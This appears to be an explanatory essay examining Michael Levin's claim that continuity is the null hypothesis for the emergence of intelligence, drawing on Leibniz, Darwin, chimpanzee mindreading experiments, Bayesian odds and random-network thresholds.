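# Continuity as the null hypothesis for the emergence of intelligence

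## What the continuity claim says and where it comes from

Supporters of the continuity claim, a position in biology and the philosophy of mind, assume that intelligence arises by degrees, both in evolution and in the growth of a single animal, unless there is strong evidence of a sharp transition. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build and repair bodies, argued for this position in a 2026 interview with the website Thought Economics. He said that if we take evolution and embryology seriously, "a continuum, a spectrum, is the null hypothesis", and anyone who wants sharp categories or great transitions has to argue for them. His reason is that everyone begins as a small blob of chemicals and ends up talking about hopes and dreams, so biologists need models of how that change happens more than they need definitions of where a line falls.

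The term "null hypothesis" comes from statistics. Researchers testing a drug start by assuming it does nothing, and keep that assumption until the patients' results differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. Levin borrows the term to place the burden of proof on his opponents, though philosophers dispute whether that rule holds outside an experiment. His opponents have to demonstrate a sharp transition, in which a small change in a cause produces a large or qualitative change in the system. For example, water is liquid at 1°C and ice at −1°C. The critical value, 0°C, is a threshold, which exists whether or not anyone has a use for it, unlike a cutoff, which people set for a practical purpose. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, gives the example of legal adults, who "snap into being at the age of 18". This cutoff is useful to courts, but in his view it doesn't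 correspond to any sharp change in the person.

How plausible the claim sounds depends a lot on what "intelligence" means, and Levin defines it broadly as how competently a system navigates a space toward the regions it prefers without getting stuck. The space may be a room, the set of possible body shapes, or the set of possible patterns of gene activity. A dog that sees food through a fence and keeps pushing at the fence is stuck, whereas a cleverer dog would briefly move away from the food to go around. The same paper defines cognition as any computation between perception and action that lets a system deal with more than the present moment, through memory or prediction.

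Neither definition mentions neurons, language or felt experience. Levin admits that his definition of intelligence is one of many, and it does favor continuity from the start, because it includes the word "degree". A critic who defines intelligence as the ability to reason in language could accept everything Levin writes about cells and still hold that language arrived abruptly.

### The TAME framework

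TAME, short for the paper's title, is Levin's proposal for comparing the minds of animals, tissues, robots, software and mixtures of these, despite how differently they are made. Its first commitment is gradualism. Levin holds that advanced minds arise continuously from simpler ones, and that looking for a sharp line between true cognition and "just physics" is hopeless.

Levin adds that a mind need not be made of neurons or any other particular material, and it need not have evolved. Evolution is a short-sighted search by random changes, and if it can produce minds, he sees no reason why engineers could not.

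Experiments must then determine how much agency a system has. The right description is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort, and Levin ranks systems on the same basis, by what it takes to change their behaviour. Assuming that a thermos knows whether to keep soup hot does not help anyone predict what it will do. Assuming agency does help with a live mouse at the top of a hill, because an observer cannot use Newton's laws to predict which way it will run.

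Levin compares all these systems by how they pursue goals. A thermostat, which measures a temperature and acts to reduce the gap from a set value, is close to his idea of the smallest possible case, the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Larger minds have larger goals. A microbe follows a chemical gradient in its immediate surroundings; a rat can plan a little, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town two months from now; some people spend their lives working for the future of the planet. Levin calls the outer limit of a system's possible goals its cognitive light cone. Capacities differ in kind as well as in amount, so he does not place all systems on a single ladder with humans at the top. He also separates the philosophy from the biology, so a reader can test his hypotheses about electrical signalling between cells without accepting that there are minds everywhere.

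### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who call the rise of intelligence continuous may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

- **Small steps in time.** Each stage differs only a little from the stage before it.
- **Degrees with borderline cases.** The property comes in amounts, and for some systems it is unsettled whether the word applies at all.
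- **Shared mechanism.** The same machinery does the work from the simplest case to the most complex.

A seesaw shows that small steps and an unchanging mechanism can still produce an abrupt change. A child sits on one end while somebody slowly pours sand into a bucket on the other. The load grows grain by grain, in steps as small as one likes, and the mechanism is always a plank, a pivot and gravity. Yet the child stays down for several minutes and then goes up within a few grains, so the child's position can't usefully be described as a matter of degree.

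Oest's *Life-mind continuity* (2024) describes a dispute among philosophers of cognition over whether human thought can differ in kind from the cognition of other animals and still be continuous with it. One group, which claims to defend continuity, holds that human thought differs in kind because it has content that can be true or false. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock objected that this difference breaks the continuity. Erik Myin and Jasper van den Herik replied that a continuous development can produce a discontinuous function without an inexplicable jump. Oest concludes that writers should state whether they mean continuity within the working of one system, between species alive today, over an individual's growth, or over evolutionary time. An organism could be continuous in its growth but discontinuous in how its finished parts work together, or the other way round.

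Levin uses all three meanings, and they are not always compatible. When he points out that nearly every cell in the body has the electrical properties that power neurons, he is arguing from shared mechanism. He can't use that argument when he places software on the same continuum as animals, because a server has no ion channels. In that case, the continuum has to consist of degrees of ability, whatever produces them.

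### Four arguments

The 2022 paper contains four separate arguments for continuity. Set out as premises and conclusions, they look like this.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From parents | A sharp line through a lineage would put a parent without cognition next to a child with it. Evolution gives no plausible instance of such a pair. | No sharp line runs through the lineage. |
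| From embryos | Every animal grows from a single cell into a creature with preferences. There is no moment in that growth at which preferences switch on. | Preferences arrive by degrees. |
| From hybrids | Between a being that has some mental property and a being that lacks it, engineers can build intermediates in any proportion. No proportion stands out as the place where the property begins. | The property has no sharp boundary. |
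| From indivisible change | Consciousness depends on the body. Bodies change gradually. | Whoever believes in a jump must name the indivisible bodily change that causes it. |

The argument from parents has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Heaps still exist, and Levin likewise writes that major differences in cognitive function "of course exist". The argument excludes a leap between one generation and the next, but few people believe in such a leap. A capacity that spread and deepened over five hundred generations would pass the parent test and still look sudden on the scale of the fossil record. Levin's wording leaves room for this, since he denies only that transitions are known to be rapid relative to the timescale of individual agents.

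The problem with the embryo argument is its premise that nothing switches on. The premise may well be true, but it is nearly the same as the conclusion, and only measurements of developing animals could establish it. In the interview, Levin describes the starting point as a blob of chemicals, but he later says that the egg and the embryo are alive the whole time, with no moment at which the non-living becomes living. An embryo therefore starts as a living cell with some three or four billion years of evolution behind it, so its growth into an animal is evidence about the step from cell to mind but tells us little about the step from chemistry to cell.

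In the hybrid argument, the most original of the four, Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need before their "true" cognition counted as the robot's own. His series starts with a human brain that drives an assistive device through electrodes and a chip, a system that is perhaps 95 percent human and 5 percent machine. It ends with a robot that carries some cultured human brain cells, with the proportions reversed. Laboratories have already connected animal brains to robotic bodies and trained a plate of neurons to operate a flight simulator. In the interview, Levin extends the series to language models. He says that every step between an ordinary person and a model on a server could be made, and that nobody will end a friendship with a neighbour because the digital share of the neighbour's brain has risen from 49 percent to 51.

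Levin's argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks the percentage itself matters. But abilities can change abruptly even when the ingredients change gradually. A car with 95 percent of its parts may not run, depending on which parts are missing. To learn whether an ability fades gradually along Levin's series, someone would have to build and test the intermediates, which nobody has done for most pairs of beings. Levin concludes that it becomes impossible to say whether the hybrid is an agent. That makes the hybrid a borderline case, but there could still be a steep change on either side of it.

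The demand for an indivisible change is a different sort of argument because it sets opponents a task. Levin makes it about consciousness and marks it as provisional. He reasons that if consciousness is embodied, and bodies can be altered a little at a time, then believers in a phase transition must say which "atomic" alteration produces the qualitative shift. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but unreasonable to require that it be indivisible. A physicist explains freezing by naming a temperature and describing how very many small interactions add up differently above and below it. A defender of thresholds in the mind could similarly propose, say, a critical degree of connection between brain regions, without having to identify a single decisive change.

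Other philosophers have taken up the argument more sympathetically. In *TAMING of the abrupt emergence* (2026), Davoody Beni and Pietarinen reconstruct it as a defence of smooth gradualism about consciousness, and hold that it works equally well for evolved and designed minds. They present the result as a modest version of a loosely panpsychist idea, panpsychism being the view that mind is present throughout nature. Levin partly leans this way himself. He suspects that the scale of consciousness may have no true zero, though he adds that a rock is probably no more conscious than its particles, because only certain kinds of organisation amplify what little is there. Continuity alone does not rule out a true zero, since a quantity can rise smoothly from exactly zero, as a car's speed does when it pulls away from the kerb.

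### What Levin would count as evidence against it

Levin revised his wording on sharp transitions before publication. In the preprint, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), he described a continuum "which has phase transitions that ramp up novel capabilities" but is still a continuous process. In the published paper, he removed the phase transitions from this passage. He still wrote that new capabilities ramp up, but said the transitions between them "have not been shown to be binary or rapid". He made another change in the opposite direction, softening a claim of continuity. In the preprint he flatly denied that any line separates a machine with living parts from a true agent, and in the published version he added the weaker claim that no convincing line has been proposed.

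Both edits change the claim from one about how the world is to one about what anyone has demonstrated so far. This suits a null hypothesis, but it also makes the claim weaker than many of its admirers suppose. Nobody has shown a transition to be sharp, but that is a reason to keep assuming continuity only for someone who already accepts it as the starting point.

Levin says that some discoveries might change his mind. He writes that TAME is "not incompatible with novel discoveries about sharp phase transitions", and gives the example of a future patient with a radical brain-computer interface. After an upgrade, the patient might be convinced, and perhaps convince others, that their consciousness had changed in kind rather than degree. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin verified in July 2026, repeats both the default and the exception,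 so this is still his position.

This test is hard to use because everyone except the patient would have only the patient's word, and Levin doubts that outside observers can establish anything definitive about consciousness. He also calls TAME "definitely incompatible" with views that cut consciousness off at a sharp line. The discovery he allows for is consistent with this only if it is a sudden rise from some consciousness to much more, rather than a sudden start from none. For cognition, which outsiders can measure, his insistence on experiment suggests a better test, which is to arrange systems in a series that differ by small steps and look for a point where the methods that work on one system abruptly fail on the next.

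### From Leibniz to life-mind continuity

The idea that nature makes no leaps is much older than the theory of evolution. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his law of continuity in 1687, and *The Principle of Continuity and Leibniz's Theory of Consciousness* (Jorgensen, 2009) sets out the several forms he gave it. In the main form, if the difference between two cases can be made smaller than any given quantity, the difference between their results must shrink in the same way. Leibniz had geometry in mind, where an ellipse turns by imperceptible stages into a parabola as one of its foci moves off to infinity.

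Leibniz used the law of continuity against Descartes's physics. Under Descartes's first rule, if two equal bodies, B and C, collide head-on at the same speed, both bounce back at that speed. Under his third rule, if C is faster, it carries B along, and the two travel on together at the average of their speeds. Suppose B's speed is *v* and C's is *v* + *d*. For every *d* above zero, C continues forward at *v* + *d*/2, which approaches *v* as *d* shrinks. But at *d* = 0, C bounces back at *v*. An immeasurably small difference in C's initial speed therefore changes its final velocity by about 2*v*. Leibniz concluded that the rules were false, and he thought one could see this before examining them in detail.

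The arguments from parents and embryos rest on the same assumption, that a tiny difference in the body makes only a tiny difference in the mind. The hybrid argument also has a counterpart in Leibniz, who believed that living things form a single chain, so closely linked that nobody could fix the point where one class ends and the next begins. Between any two beings there would be others, as many as could exist together. In Levin's version, engineers would build the links missing from nature. Leibniz also applied his law of continuity to awareness, writing that noticeable perceptions come by degrees from perceptions too small to notice. He treated rest as infinitely slow motion, much as Levin is inclined to treat apparent mindlessness as a very small amount of mind.

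Leibniz and Levin differ on what could overturn the principle. Leibniz derived it from the wisdom of God, who creates as a perfect geometer, so he held that any theory that violated it was wrong. Levin's version rests on biology, so evidence could overturn it. Biological lineages also aren't continuous in Leibniz's strict sense, which requires an intermediate between any two members of a series, because there is no generation between a mother and her daughter.

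Charles Darwin adopted the maxim in its Latin form, *natura non facit saltum*, which Thomas Henry Huxley, one of his strongest supporters, thought was a mistake. Huxley wrote to Darwin the day before *On the Origin of Species* went on sale (*From T. H. Huxley 23 November 1859*). He told Darwin that he had thrown the burden of proof onto his adversaries, but complained that he had taken on "an unnecessary difficulty" by adopting the maxim so unreservedly. Nature, Huxley believed, "does make small jumps". So the question of who must prove what came up at the start, and Huxley already saw that a person could accept natural selection without accepting that it always works smoothly.

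Darwin extended the principle to the mind in 1871, when he wrote that the mental gap between humans and their nearest animal relatives, however wide, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He reasoned that if intermediate forms connect a low mental power with a high one, the high one could have developed from the low one. This conclusion is more modest than Levin's because it allows for gradual development without settling whether we should presume it.

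The best-known rival came from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, whose *Emergent Evolution* appeared in 1923. Morgan accepted evolution without miracles, but he held that certain stages bring something new, first life and later mind and reflective thought, which nobody could have predicted from full knowledge of the stage below. He took his model from chemistry. When carbon combines with sulphur, the compound weighs as much as the two elements together, but many of its other properties belong to neither element. On this view, evolution can proceed by steps as small as Darwin proposed and still produce something new in kind, so evidence for small steps doesn't count against Morgan. Under Levin's rule, whoever believes in an "emergent new category" has to argue for it, so the burden would still fall on those who hold a view like Morgan's.

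A later version of the continuity claim concerns life and mind directly. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, drawing on Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, distinguished two theses that have since become standard. Weak continuity is the thesis that everything with a mind is alive, though not everything alive has a mind. Strong continuity is the thesis that life and mind share a pattern of organisation, and that mind's pattern is an enriched version of the one found in all living things. Oest objects that the second thesis is not a stronger form of the first, because the first concerns which things have minds and the second concerns what minds are made of. Answering either question leaves the other open, since two categories could cover exactly the same creatures by accident, without sharing a common principle.

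Levin belongs to this tradition but departs from its weak thesis. He reports finding simple cognitive abilities in systems that few people would call alive, including sorting algorithms a few lines long, and he told his interviewer that the distinction between living and non-living does not much interest him. His view comes closest to what Oest calls psycho-limited life, in which everything alive has some degree of mind, and so do some things that were never alive.

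## Who bears the burden of proof in animal psychology

Levin's rule that anyone who believes in a sharp category must argue for it is similar to a practice in animal psychology. Researchers there have long used a "null hypothesis" to decide who bears the burden of proof, and philosophers have closely examined whether this is justified. Much of the debate has been about whether chimpanzees know what another chimpanzee can see.

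### The chimpanzee experiments

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare and colleagues (2000) made pairs of chimpanzees, one dominant and one subordinate, compete for food. Dominant chimpanzees take nearly all the food they can see. The two animals waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, behind doors raised just enough for each to look in and see the other looking. In the main test, one piece of food lay in the open and another behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. When the doors opened, the subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the exposed one.

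The researchers gave the subordinate a head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. This ruled out the possibility that it was watching which way its rival was heading and going elsewhere. Tomasello (2022) describes two further controls in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. In one, the experimenters lowered the dominant's door before the subordinate chose, so that there was no rival to watch, and subordinates still preferred the food the dominant had not been able to see. In the other, the barrier was transparent, and subordinates chose the two pieces equally often.

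Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then asked whether a subordinate keeps track of what a dominant has seen. They hid a piece of food behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side. The dominant either watched, had its door closed, or watched the hiding but missed a later move to the other bag. The subordinate faced the same scene each time it chose, and only what the dominant had seen earlier differed. The nine subordinates, tested in 33 pairings, got more of the food when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. In each comparison, eight subordinates' results differed between conditions, and all eight did better when the dominant had missed the event.

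When a dominant had watched the experimenters hide the food and was then replaced by one that had not, the subordinates adjusted to the newcomer. But they showed no consistent preference when choosing between a piece the dominant had seen the experimenters hide and one it had not. Hare and colleagues attributed this failure to the changed nature of the competition. They may be right, but they explained the result after the fact, and defenders of their view criticize opponents for doing the same.

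Psychologists call the ability to track what others see, know or want "mindreading". In 2007, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli denied that anybody had shown it in an animal. On their behaviour-reading hypothesis, chimpanzees follow rules about things they can observe, such as that a rival with a clear line of sight to food will defend it. A mindreading chimpanzee would notice the same line of sight, infer that the rival sees the food, and so predict that it will defend the food. Supporters of behaviour-reading consider it simpler because it leaves out the inference about what the rival sees. As Bausman and Halina (2018) recount in *Not Null Enough*, Penn and Povinelli called behaviour-reading the null hypothesis and held that until somebody falsified it, there could be no evidence for mindreading.

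It is very hard to test whether a chimpanzee infers that a rival sees food or only follows a rule about the rival's behaviour, because any sign that would support the inference could also appear in the rule. Tomasello reports that apes which had learned nothing about noise in earlier tests chose a silent route to food when a distracted human might otherwise have heard them. Someone who favours the rule-based explanation can add a rule about noise. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complained that such explanations feel ad hoc, since there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rule.

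Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, made the complaint more precise. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they come from a severe test, which is a procedure that could have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was. The food experiments were a severe test of mindreading, because subordinates might have shown no preference for hidden food, but not of behaviour-reading, because its supporters proposed their rule after they knew the result.

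Most researchers in the field now accept that chimpanzees understand something about what others see. Critics disputed the original food experiments, but *Vicarious representation*, a theoretical paper on social cognition, reports a successful replication with adequate controls. Whether apes understand what others believe is less settled. In *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, Bugnyar (2017) describes an experiment in which great apes passed a test devised for infants, which measures where the subject looks in anticipation of what someone will do. Tomasello doubts that looking is enough to show an understanding of belief, and notes that apes have consistently failed when they had to act on another's false belief.

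### Why statisticians favour a null

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their method of testing hypotheses in the 1920s and 1930s. A researcher using it tests a null hypothesis against an alternative and can make two kinds of error: rejecting a true null (a false positive) or keeping a false one (a false negative). Researchers usually limit the rate of false positives to 5 percent but accept a false negative rate of 20 percent or more, which puts the burden of proof on whoever argues for the alternative. Neyman and Pearson considered this balance a practical matter and compared it to deciding how many judges' votes a court should need for a conviction, which depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

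Bausman and Halina give a better reason for privileging the null hypothesis, based on how experiments work. Suppose researchers want to know whether caffeine improves memory. Their volunteers also differ in age, education and much else. The researchers hold some of these factors constant and spread the others at random across two groups, only one of which gets caffeine. Everyone within a group has had the same dose, so the variation in scores there must have other causes. From that variation, the researchers calculate how often those other causes alone would produce a gap between the groups as large as the one they found. The null hypothesis is that those causes are enough to explain the gap. It is privileged because the researchers already know that these causes are at work and have measured how much they matter, not because it is simple.

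Failing to reject the null also establishes little. Caffeine may do nothing, or the experiment may have been too small to detect its effect. Statisticians recommend that a study have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which still means missing up to one in five, and studies of behaviour often fall well short of that. Philosophers of statistics use the term "fallacy of acceptance" for treating a failure to reject the null as positive evidence for it.

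The statistical nulls in the chimpanzee experiments concerned things like the order of trials and the placement of the food. Once the researchers had rejected those, mindreading and behaviour-reading were competing explanations of a real effect. Nobody had measured the influence of the chimpanzees' supposed behavioural rules, or shown that the chimpanzees had the particular rules that the behaviour-reading explanation requires. Bausman and Halina therefore call behaviour-reading a pseudo-null. Its supporters privilege it as if it were a statistical null because it is simple, but they lack the experimental setting that would justify doing so.

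They found the same practice in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory explains how common or rare each species in a community is by chance, migration and the appearance of new species, without any competitive differences between species. Hubbell argued that when this theory fits the data, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants a more complex one. But Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala built a model with strong selection that was mathematically equivalent to a version of Hubbell's, so no data on abundance could favour his account over theirs. Hubbell needed some other reason to prefer his account, and calling it the null was not a reason.

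### Is the continuity claim a pseudo-null?

Like Penn and Povinelli, Levin wants his view treated as the null hypothesis outside any experiment. If researchers tested an ability across a series of animals, the statistical null would be that the animals do not differ in that ability, apart from noise. A smooth rise and a sudden jump would both count against it. Unlike the hypothesis that caffeine has no effect, the continuity claim describes the shape of a change that everyone agrees took place.

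Continuity is also not clearly the simpler hypothesis. One way to measure simplicity is to count the adjustable numbers in a model. A straight line has two, its height and its slope. A step has three: the level before, the level after and the point where it happens. A smooth S-shaped curve between two levels usually has four, because its steepness can also vary. By this count, a step is simpler than the smooth curve that most resembles it. Bausman and Halina make a similar point about ecology, where Hubbell's theory leaves out a cause but has three adjustable numbers, while an older model based on selection has two.

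Their warning about keeping a null hypothesis applies to Levin too. Part of his case is that nobody has shown the transitions to be rapid, but this is evidence for continuity only if somebody has looked with methods that could have detected a rapid one. A researcher who compares a worm, a mouse and a human will find three levels of ability whether the rise between them was smooth or sudden, so the comparison is not what Halina would call a severe test of continuity.

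Levin can defend himself by pointing out that Bausman and Halina are attacking hypotheses favoured for their simplicity, whereas he appeals to evolution and embryology. They would object equally to privileging a hypothesis for another virtue, such as generality, but they treat evidence differently. If "null" only means that a hypothesis has more evidence behind it, or a higher probability before the next experiment, they ask its supporters to say so and to drop the comparison with statistical testing. Levin could accept this and keep much of his position, but he would then need to estimate how probable continuity is and give some grounds for the estimate.

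Some psychologists want to go further and make continuity the default for all of cognitive science. In the opinion article *Beyond discretization*, Di Pietro and Viviani (2026) call it the "natural null hypothesis" for psychological constructs, to be kept unless strong evidence shows otherwise. They base this partly on Leibniz's law and partly on laboratory examples. When people have to name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, "sky" in blue ink interferes more than "house". Experimenters who sort words into "matching" and "conflicting" lose that difference. In related tasks, experimenters often vary the share of conflicting trials between blocks of trials. An estimate of what participants expect, updated after every trial, predicts their behaviour better than the block's fixed share.

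Both examples are good reasons to measure by degrees. Di Pietro and Viviani point out that researchers who start with two categories can never discover whether the boundary between them is real, while a genuine discontinuity would show up on a continuous scale. They are right, but this doesn't show how often such discontinuities exist. A chemist needs a finely marked thermometer to locate a freezing point, and the fine marks are no reason to doubt that there is one. The examples also concern how adults handle words and expectations within a single session, so they provide little evidence about how an ability first arose.

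### Rules that disagree about the same animal

The preference for behaviour-reading goes back to Morgan's canon, named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the psychologist who later wrote *Emergent Evolution*. According to the canon, psychologists should prefer the plausible explanation of an animal's behaviour that involves the lowest mental faculty. If a chimpanzee takes the hidden food, they should therefore explain this as behaviour-reading.

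The continuity claim leads to the opposite presumption about the same chimpanzee. Since humans read minds and chimpanzees are among their nearest relatives, we should presume that chimpanzees also read minds to some degree. The primatologist Frans de Waal used this reasoning to argue that cognitive similarity should be the default assumption for humans and their close relatives. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss contrast his view with Povinelli's worry that a fixation on similarities would prevent psychologists from investigating what is distinctive about humans, or about chimpanzees.

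In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk proposed that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already read behaviour, and that the human line later added a separate system for thinking about mental states. Such a system could have developed in small steps, but it would still be a new kind of mechanism in one lineage, so Levin's rule would put the burden of proof on Povinelli. Morgan's canon would instead require de Waal to argue for mindreading in the chimpanzee.

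The conflict is less severe on a historical reading of Morgan's canon. Most psychologists take the canon as a rule about simplicity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites work by Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich showing that Morgan rejected simplicity as a basis for choosing between explanations. He reasoned that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so are rarer in nature. This is an argument from evidence, so other evidence can outweigh it. A faculty's rarity among animals in general is a reason to doubt that a beetle has it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the closest relatives of a species known to have it do.

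Irina Mikhalevich would keep the null hypothesis but change how researchers choose it. *Experiment and Animal Minds* (Mikhalevich 2014) argued that psychologists underestimate animals because they choose the most parsimonious hypothesis as their null. In the published version, Mikhalevich proposed choosing the hypothesis with the best evidence instead. This is a clear improvement, but the evidence can itself depend on the old default. Many psychologists prefer to explain behaviour by associative learning, in which an animal links events that tend to occur together, because they find it in so many animals. Mikhalevich noticed that if researchers credit association whenever it fits the data, it will look more widespread than it is.

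Andrews and Huss argue that there is no epistemic reason to favour either default. Psychologists learn that a false positive is worse than a false negative, and the sceptics conclude that wrongly crediting an animal with a human trait is worse than wrongly denying it one. Whether that follows depends on what a false negative is. If it means only withholding judgement about a trait the animal has, it is the milder mistake, but that does not show why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null. If it means asserting that the animal lacks the trait, the researcher has said something false, which is no better than a false positive.

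Kristin Andrews has since proposed reversing the default for consciousness. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) describes her 2024 argument that researchers should assume all animals are conscious, because they will make faster progress by asking how animals are conscious than by asking which ones are.

Other philosophers reject defaults altogether. In *Evidence in Default*, Dacey (2023) proposes keeping significance tests for statistical hypotheses but dropping the idea that researchers should presume one model of an animal's mind until it is refuted. Elliott Sober holds that false positives and false negatives are both bad, and that researchers can best limit them by making no default commitment. He also thinks appeals to simplicity are meaningful only given specific background assumptions.

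A study of rooks shows how a null hypothesis can become almost impossible to reject. The birds had to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. Seven of eight learned to do it and then solved a second version. Only one, Guillem, also solved two more versions that had no useful visual cue in common, and the experimenters suggested tentatively that he might have understood the physics. But *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* describes a powerful form of associative learning, probably present in almost all vertebrates, that could explain even Guillem's success. If that is the null hypothesis, passing the standard tests of causal reasoning will never be enough to reject it. The paper proposes comparing animals' errors, biases and limits as well as whether they pass, because animals with the same mechanism should fail in the same ways.

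The same paper discusses an argument by Sober that gives Levin's side some support. If two related species behave alike, and researchers know what produces the behaviour in one, this is evidence that the same mechanism produces it in the other. With humans as the known case, the argument favours mindreading in chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are also related to many animals that solve problems by association. The argument favours learned rules if those animals are the known case, so common descent is evidence to weigh on both sides.

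Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, thinks much of the disagreement goes away once people say what an assumption is for. He distinguishes four purposes:

- **Scientific theory.** Researchers should assume what the evidence best supports, preferably as a probability.
- **Scientific practice.** They should assume whatever leads to new questions and findings, which may differ from what they believe.
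- **Ethical theory.** People should balance the harm of treating an unfeeling thing as conscious against the harm of treating a conscious being as a thing.
- **Ethical practice.** They should adopt rules that real people and institutions will follow, even if these are cruder than the ideal.

Sebo was writing about consciousness, but his first two purposes fit the continuity claim well. When Levin says that biologists need models of how a blob of chemicals becomes a person, he is recommending a working hypothesis, which could be excellent even if several of the steps turned out to be abrupt.

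### The default as prior odds

If the continuity claim is about what is probable, its supporters can state it as odds. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more probable the data are if there is a threshold than if the change is smooth. Suppose a biologist favours smooth change by 4 to 1, so the odds on a threshold are 1/4. To end up favouring a threshold by 20 to 1, the biologist needs evidence of strength 80, since 1/4 × 80 = 20. A colleague who starts from even odds needs evidence of strength 20. The last column of the table assumes independent experiments, each providing evidence of strength 3.

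| Starting odds | Strength needed to reach 20 to 1 for a threshold | Experiments of strength 3 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for smooth change | 80 | 4 |
| Even | 20 | 3 |
| 4 to 1 for a threshold | 5 | 2 |

With a default of this size, a believer in thresholds needs one extra experiment. If Levin's supporters mean a stronger default, such as 1,000 to 1, the required strength is 20,000, which takes ten experiments. Calling both defaults "null" hides this difference.

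Using odds also lets the biologist weigh weak evidence more fairly. If an experiment could not distinguish a threshold from a steep but smooth rise, its strength is about 1, so the biologist's odds are still 4 to 1, an 80 percent probability of smooth change. Under the pseudo-null rule, continuity would remain the accepted explanation after the same experiment.

The most direct justification for the 4 to 1 odds would be a count. If four out of five well-studied transitions of the relevant kind had proved smooth, 4 to 1 would be a sensible starting point for the next one. Someone would have to decide which transitions to count, since changes in body size, new mental abilities and chemical reactions might give very different proportions. They would also have to leave out cases that nobody had tested properly. If biologists record every unclear case as gradual because that is the default, the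 count will favour continuity for the same reason that association looks so widespread among animals.

Heredity also justifies a narrower claim. Because offspring resemble their parents, the claim that generations differ by small steps may deserve odds far better than 4 to 1. Those odds do not carry over to the claim that an ability comes in degrees, because small steps in a cause do not guarantee small steps in its effect, as the seesaw example showed. They apply even less to software, which has no biological parents.

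The harm a mistake would do can't justify the 4 to 1 either, and should be counted in the 20 instead. A court that is very afraid of convicting the innocent demands stronger proof before it convicts, but this doesn't make the defendant any less likely to be guilty. Similarly, someone who thinks it would be disastrous to announce a threshold wrongly can wait for odds of 100 to 1 without pretending that thresholds are rare.

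Without a good count, Sebo's advice about consciousness is a reasonable guide here too. He suggests starting from a middling probability, or from a range as wide as 10 to 90 percent, and narrowing it as evidence arrives. A researcher who starts with a 10 percent probability that a threshold exists has odds of 9 to 1 against it, and would need evidence of strength 180 to reach 20 to 1 in favour. A researcher who starts at 90 percent would need a strength of a little over 2. An experiment of strength 10 would therefore leave the first researcher almost undecided and the second nearly certain, while an experiment of strength 200 would put both past 20 to 1.

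## How to tell a sharp transition from a steep but smooth rise

To tell a threshold from a steep but smooth rise, researchers need to know what each would look like. Random networks are a good first example because they change abruptly after many tiny steps, and mathematicians can calculate exactly where the change happens.

### Small steps across a threshold

Suppose a network starts as a million unconnected points, called nodes, and gains links one at a time between pairs picked at random. Two nodes belong to the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. Here *c* is the average number of links per node, and *S* is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster.

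*The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of network theory, derives *S* with a short argument. Let *u* be the chance that a random node lies outside the giant cluster. A node is outside only if all its neighbours are, so a node with *k* neighbours is outside with probability *u*^*k*. The number of neighbours varies randomly around *c*, and averaging over that variation gives *u* = exp(−*c*(1 − *u*)). Since *S* = 1 − *u*, this becomes:

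*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*)

*S* = 0 always solves the equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows when there is another solution by plotting each side against *S*. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, while the right side starts from zero with a slope of *c* and then bends downwards. If *c* is 1 or less, the curve never meets the line again. If *c* is more than 1, the curve starts out above the line and crosses it later, and the value of *S* where they cross is the size of the giant cluster.

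| Average links per node (*c*) | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest cluster (*S*) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

These values are exact only for an infinitely large network, but a network of a million nodes comes close. At *c* = 0.9, a random node belongs to a cluster of about ten nodes on average. At *c* = 1.1, a single cluster contains about 176,000 nodes. Each node reached by following links outward leads to about *c* new ones on average, so the search runs out of new nodes when *c* is below 1 but can keep growing when *c* is above 1.

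Yet no single link makes much difference. Each one raises *c* by 0.000002, so it takes 100,000 of them to get from 0.9 to 1.1. Even at the threshold, the largest cluster has only around 10,000 nodes, so a link that joined it to another of the same size would change *S* by about one percentage point. Levin's argument from parents involves looking for two neighbours in a series that differ greatly. This series has no such pair, yet it has a threshold. Some theories of the origin of life apply similar mathematics to autocatalytic networks, in which molecules speed up one another's production.

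### Jumps and kinks

Physicists divide phase transitions into two kinds. In a first-order transition, some property of the system jumps. When water boils at 100°C, it turns into steam that takes up more than a thousand times the volume. In a continuous phase transition nothing jumps, but the behaviour still changes at a critical value. As iron heats up, its magnetism weakens continuously until it reaches zero at about 770°C, and it stays at zero above that. The random network also has a continuous transition. *S* is zero up to *c* = 1 and roughly 2(*c* − 1) just above it, so its graph has a kink at *c* = 1.

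A "continuous" phase transition is continuous only in the sense that its curve has no gap. The network still changes in kind at a precise value, from having no giant cluster to having one. Showing that intelligence arose through a continuous phase transition would therefore count against the continuity claim.

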